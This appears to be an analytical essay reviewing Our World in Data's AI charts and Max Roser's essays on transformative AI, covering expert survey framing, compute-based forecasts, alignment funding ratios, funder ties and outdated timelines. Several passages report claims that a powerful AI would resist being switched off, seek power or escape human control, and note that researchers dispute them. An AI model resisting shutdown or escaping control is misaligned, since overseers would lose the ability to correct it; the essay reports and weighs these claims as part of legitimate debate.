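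Meta, which owned Papers with Code, shut it down in July 2025. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) reports that the leaderboards are gone and the address now leads to a page of popular papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Codesota offers itself as a replacement. Coursera reports that the old data are still public. In June 2026, Niels Rogge of Hugging Face described an attempt to revive the site, in which AI agents read papers and build leaderboards, and he checks the results.

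The closure affects the three charts differently. Epoch AI can continue its count because it also searches company announcements, research papers and other sites. The ImageNet chart will be harder to update. Its history can still be checked against the saved data, but new results will have to come from another source, which may apply different criteria for which results qualify.

### Is disclosure enough?

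Our World in Data discloses most of this on its data pages, including the dollar unit, the compute threshold, Microsoft's regional averages and OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. It also gives the source, the processing and the date of the last update. It asks users to cite the data providers, and its suggested citations put the provider's name first. When the Council leaves out a unit that Our World in Data supplied, the Council is mostly to blame.

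The reply is much less persuasive for the human-comparison chart. Its data page gives the date range and explains the labels, but it omits the most important caveat, that a high score may not reflect the ability it is meant to measure. The site's general offer of free reuse also doesn't cover these scores, because the underlying record lists them as "© 2024 Contextual AI" and marks them as not for redistribution.

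People who see only a copied image are also unlikely to see a disclosure on a separate page. Printing the name of the test beside each ability, as the White House did in 2024, would at least let them see that "complex reasoning" means a score on BIG-Bench Hard.

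## Do the essays frame transformative AI fairly?

Max Roser's essays go further than the charts by arguing for a view of where AI is heading and what people should do about it. He makes this case most fully in Our World in Data's essay on AI's impact. He writes that technology has already changed human life beyond recognition, and that a family of hunter-gatherers from 20,000 years ago would be surprised to find themselves on a plane. Such changes used to take generations but now happen within a lifetime. Many experts expect human-level AI within decades, and Roser wants the public to help decide how it develops because the results could be extremely good or extremely bad.

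History shows that technology can transform the world, but not whether or when AI will. Much of Roser's case therefore depends on surveys of experts. He also suggests that people dismiss the idea because they underestimate how quickly technology changes things, know intelligent machines from films, and struggle to picture a very different world. These explanations may all be right, but they aren't evidence that AI will transform the world.

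### Human-level or transformative?

The concept of human-level AI is helpful because everyone knows roughly what people can do, but Roser thinks the comparison can also mislead. Computers already have much more memory and speed than people, so a machine that could do everything people can would be far better than them at many things. Machines also fail in ways that people don't. Roser's example is an AI-generated picture of a horse with five legs.

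The term "transformative AI" avoids the comparison with human intelligence because it describes an effect on the world, without specifying what the system can do. Roser takes his wording, AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, gave the term a measurable definition, as software that raises the growth of world output to 20–30% a year. At that pace the world economy would double every 2.6 to 3.8 years, compared with about 23 years at 3% growth.

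Roser says that human-level AI would certainly be transformative, though transformative AI might arrive without it. He relies on the first claim when he concludes, from surveys about human-level AI, that most people who study the question see an even chance of *transformative* AI within 50 years. But in the main survey, the researchers told participants to "think feasibility, not adoption". If machines could do every job but laws or public distrust kept them out of most workplaces, AI would be human-level without being transformative. Roser's inference is reasonable, but the surveyed experts did not make it.

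### What did the experts say?

The first chart in Our World in Data's timelines essay shows the answers of 356 researchers to a 2022 survey led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Her team asked them by what year they thought there would be a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half gave a date before 2061.

The team contacted 4,271 people, and 738 (17%) took part. The 356 are only 8% of those contacted, but this understates the response, because the team gives different questions to different people and many of the other 382 participants probably never saw this one. Roser warns in an endnote that those who answered may not be representative. He adds that in similar surveys, participants and non-participants differed only slightly in things like citations and years in the field, but that does not rule out different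 opinions about AI.

A larger survey followed in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,778 researchers took part, 15% of those contacted. Only 7.6% had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This is some evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the results, but it also means that most participants, though experts in AI, had not thought much about this question.

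The wording of the question makes a much bigger difference. Grace's team asked some people when machines could do all *tasks* and others when machines could do all *occupations*. Since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, the answers should be similar. They are generations apart:

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
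| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why. People asked the occupations question had first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Perhaps this made the obstacles to automation more vivid.

Dates also depend on how people express their forecasts. In 2023, people who named a year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level AI put it 17 years away on average, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

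Roser mentions these problems, but mostly outside the main text. In the main text, he warns that experts are often poor at forecasting their own field, and quotes Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years and then flew two years later. He gives framing effects one sentence, with no numbers. The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, 2061 against 2138 (two years later than the figure Grace and colleagues now give), appears only in the appendix, and the response rate is in an endnote. Roser conceals nothing, but the 77-year gap should have been next to the chart, because someone who reads only the main text will see 2061 without learning that a very similar question produced a much later date.

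### The other forecasts on the chart

A second, larger chart adds forecasts from outside the surveys. One is from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events and see how accurate they were. In November 2022, its users saw an even chance of artificial general intelligence (roughly, human-level AI) by 2040. In March, their estimate had been 2058. They may have been responding sensibly to news, but a forecast that moves 18 years within months is not a stable basis for planning.

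Cotra's forecast is based on training compute. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative system, and then when someone could afford that much. One of her approaches uses the computation a human brain performs by about age 32, which is roughly a billion seconds. If the brain performed the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, to take a round number, the total would be:

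10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The largest AI model on record in January 2025 had used about 50 times as much computation as this estimate for the human brain. It did not lead to economic growth of 20–30% a year, so either brains do more computation than estimated or machines need more training than people do. Cotra combined several such hypotheses and called the idea of measuring brain computation "conceptually fraught and empirically murky".

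If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, even a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing power would shift the forecast date of transformative AI by only about five years. The error would matter much more if growth slowed. Cotra's central estimate in 2020 was 2050, with plausible scenarios from 2040 to 2090. In 2022 she moved her central estimate to 2040.

Roser says the chart shows the forecasts of 1,128 people: 812 survey participants, 315 Metaculus users and Cotra. The total is less impressive than it sounds, because these people were forecasting different things. Roser himself says the definitions "differ very much".

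### Is alignment research outspent 2,000 to one?

Roser's most quotable statistic is about money. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent $10–50 million in 2020 on the alignment problem, the risk that nobody could control a powerful AI system even if it harmed people. Companies invested $153 billion in AI that year, which Roser describes as more than 2,000 times as much. His own figures give an even higher ratio:

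$153 billion ÷ $50 million = 3,060

$153 billion ÷ $10 million = 15,300

The two figures are not really comparable, though. According to Roser's endnote, Ord's is a projection from a 2017 estimate, not a count of 2020 spending. The investment figure covers money for any purpose, including products and sales. Such totals can also include acquisitions, where the money goes to a company's previous owners and need not fund any research. Some of the $153 billion may also have paid for safety work inside companies. Comparing all the investment in an industry with the budget for one research problem will nearly always produce a huge ratio.

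A fairer comparison would set spending on alignment research against spending on research to make AI more capable. If capability research received only a tenth of the $153 billion, which is a guess, it would still get at least 306 times as much as alignment research. Roser is therefore right that alignment work had very little money, but his ratio does not show how AI developers divide their research budgets.

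It is also out of date. Longview's *TED Talk Factsheet* (2023) puts the cost of increasing AI safety funding tenfold at $1 billion, which implies that funding was already about $100 million a year. That is twice the top of Ord's range, though "AI safety" may cover more than alignment.

### Do the essays favour one side?

There is some evidence that Roser's choice of sources skews his account of timelines towards earlier dates. He puts Cotra's model on the main chart but mentions Tom Davidson's 2021 report only in the appendix, without giving its result. Grace and colleagues cite a review in which Davidson's approach gives a median date after 2100 and another model gives one after 3000. Including either result would have made the chart look very different.

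Roser writes that many leading AI researchers see the alignment problem as an extremely large danger. "Many" is fair, since 48% of those who answered Grace's 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. But many others disagree, and Roser does not cite them. In another 2022 survey, 64% of computational linguistics researchers rejected the statement that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In a third survey, published after the essay, superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts.

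The computer scientist Oren Etzioni objected to this general picture of expert opinion in his 2016 article *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, which Grace and colleagues cite. The article appeared six years before Roser's essay, so it is not a criticism of Our World in Data.

Roser also states one disputed point too firmly when he writes that a powerful AI "will" pursue the goal of not being switched off. In 2023, Grace's team asked researchers how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The median participant rated only one, "take actions to attain power", below an even chance. Seeking power isn't the same as resisting shutdown, but the two are closely related, and researchers had not settled the matter.

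Another objection is that the essays mix advocacy with data. The charity's legal purpose is to present "objective, impartial research", while Our World in Data describes its mission as increasing understanding and driving "informed action". In the impact essay, Roser asks for public money and attention, and hopes that more people will make a career of AI safety. He does so openly, in the first person, and does not call for any particular law or for a halt to AI development, which he thinks would be very hard to achieve. But the essay appears on the same site as the data, with the same kind of citation box, so a journalist who cites it as "according to Our World in Data" can make Roser's opinion sound like a statistic.

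Some readers may also feel that he gives too much space to long-term risk and too little to harm that AI already causes. His main example of present harm is the Netherlands, where authorities using an AI system falsely accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many poor families suffered, and the government resigned in 2021. He also covers disinformation, mass surveillance, job losses and concentrated wealth, and says work on all of AI's social harms is under-resourced.

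The essays still emphasise alignment. Roser spends several paragraphs explaining how an AI might escape control but mentions racial and gender discrimination only in an endnote. The researchers in Grace's 2023 survey had different priorities. Asked about 11 possible problems over the next 30 years, 86% said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. They ranked a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals seventh, just below bias. But 54% called the problem Roser describes, an AI that does what people ask for and not what they want, very important or among the most important in the field.

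### Who pays for the work?

Our World in Data's funding page refers readers to the charity's annual report. Global Change Data Lab's *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026) names the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust as the sources of £1.9 million in restricted grants in 2025, mostly for work on health, development and climate. Another £278,000 came from 886 individual donors. The report doesn't name the donors behind the largest item, £2.2 million in unrestricted grants and donations, so the charity's own documents don't show whether those donors also support AI safety work.

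At least one recent donor to Our World in Data also funds groups that work on AI. The grants list on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page includes $300,000 in 2024 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for general support of Our World in Data. In the same year, Tallinn gave $1 million to the Center for AI Safety for general support and $600,000 to Epoch AI. His gift to Our World in Data was worth between 5% and 6% of the charity's income that year. It cannot explain the argument in Roser's essays, because he had published them by March 2023. In 2024 the charity also spent £158,509 from Google.org, the charitable arm of a leading AI developer, on charts about the UN's development goals.

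The overlap among Roser's sources matters more than any gift to the site. Karnofsky and Cotra both worked at Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving (Klemin, 2025, *Monthly Newsletter*). Open Philanthropy also helped pay for Grace's research, as did the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* records that Open Philanthropy recommended $4.1 million for Epoch AI as part of its work on AI risk. So the definition of transformative AI, the main survey and the compute data all have ties to one funder that worries about advanced AI. These ties don't show that the research is biased, and people who worry about a problem are the most likely to pay for data on it. But agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected.

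### Have the forecasts fallen behind?

The opposite criticism is that the essays now make AI progress look too slow. Roser edited the impact and history essays without updating their content. In December 2025, the timelines essay still gave the Metaculus forecast from November 2022. In November 2026, Our World in Data's topic page still put human-level AI "within the following decades", adding that some experts expected it much sooner.

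Forecasts have since moved much earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined date for machines that can do all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, a change of 13 years, after moving by only one year in the previous six. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but researchers from the two original ones answered much like the full group, so the change in sample probably does not explain the shift. Grace and colleagues also report that the Metaculus date had moved to 2031 by 2025, nine years earlier than the date in Roser's essay.

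Even the newer forecasts may be too cautious. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the exception, having been slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, less than half of what models achieved by September. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI systems solved several such problems in 2026.

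Todd's results cover short-term measures such as test scores and revenue, so we can't use them to set a new date for human-level AI, which on Grace's definition would also require machines that can wire a house or perform surgery. But the results do weaken the complaint that Roser chose sources that exaggerated the pace of progress, since later forecasts have moved towards the early end of his chart. They are much weaker evidence about alignment, because faster progress does not show that people will lose control of AI.

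Roser wrote in an endnote that future updates to the timelines essay would aim to include the dates by which experts give human-level AI a higher probability, such as 80%. Those dates would be useful because a 50% chance by 2061 leaves a 50% chance that it will take longer. The December 2025 version still did not include them.
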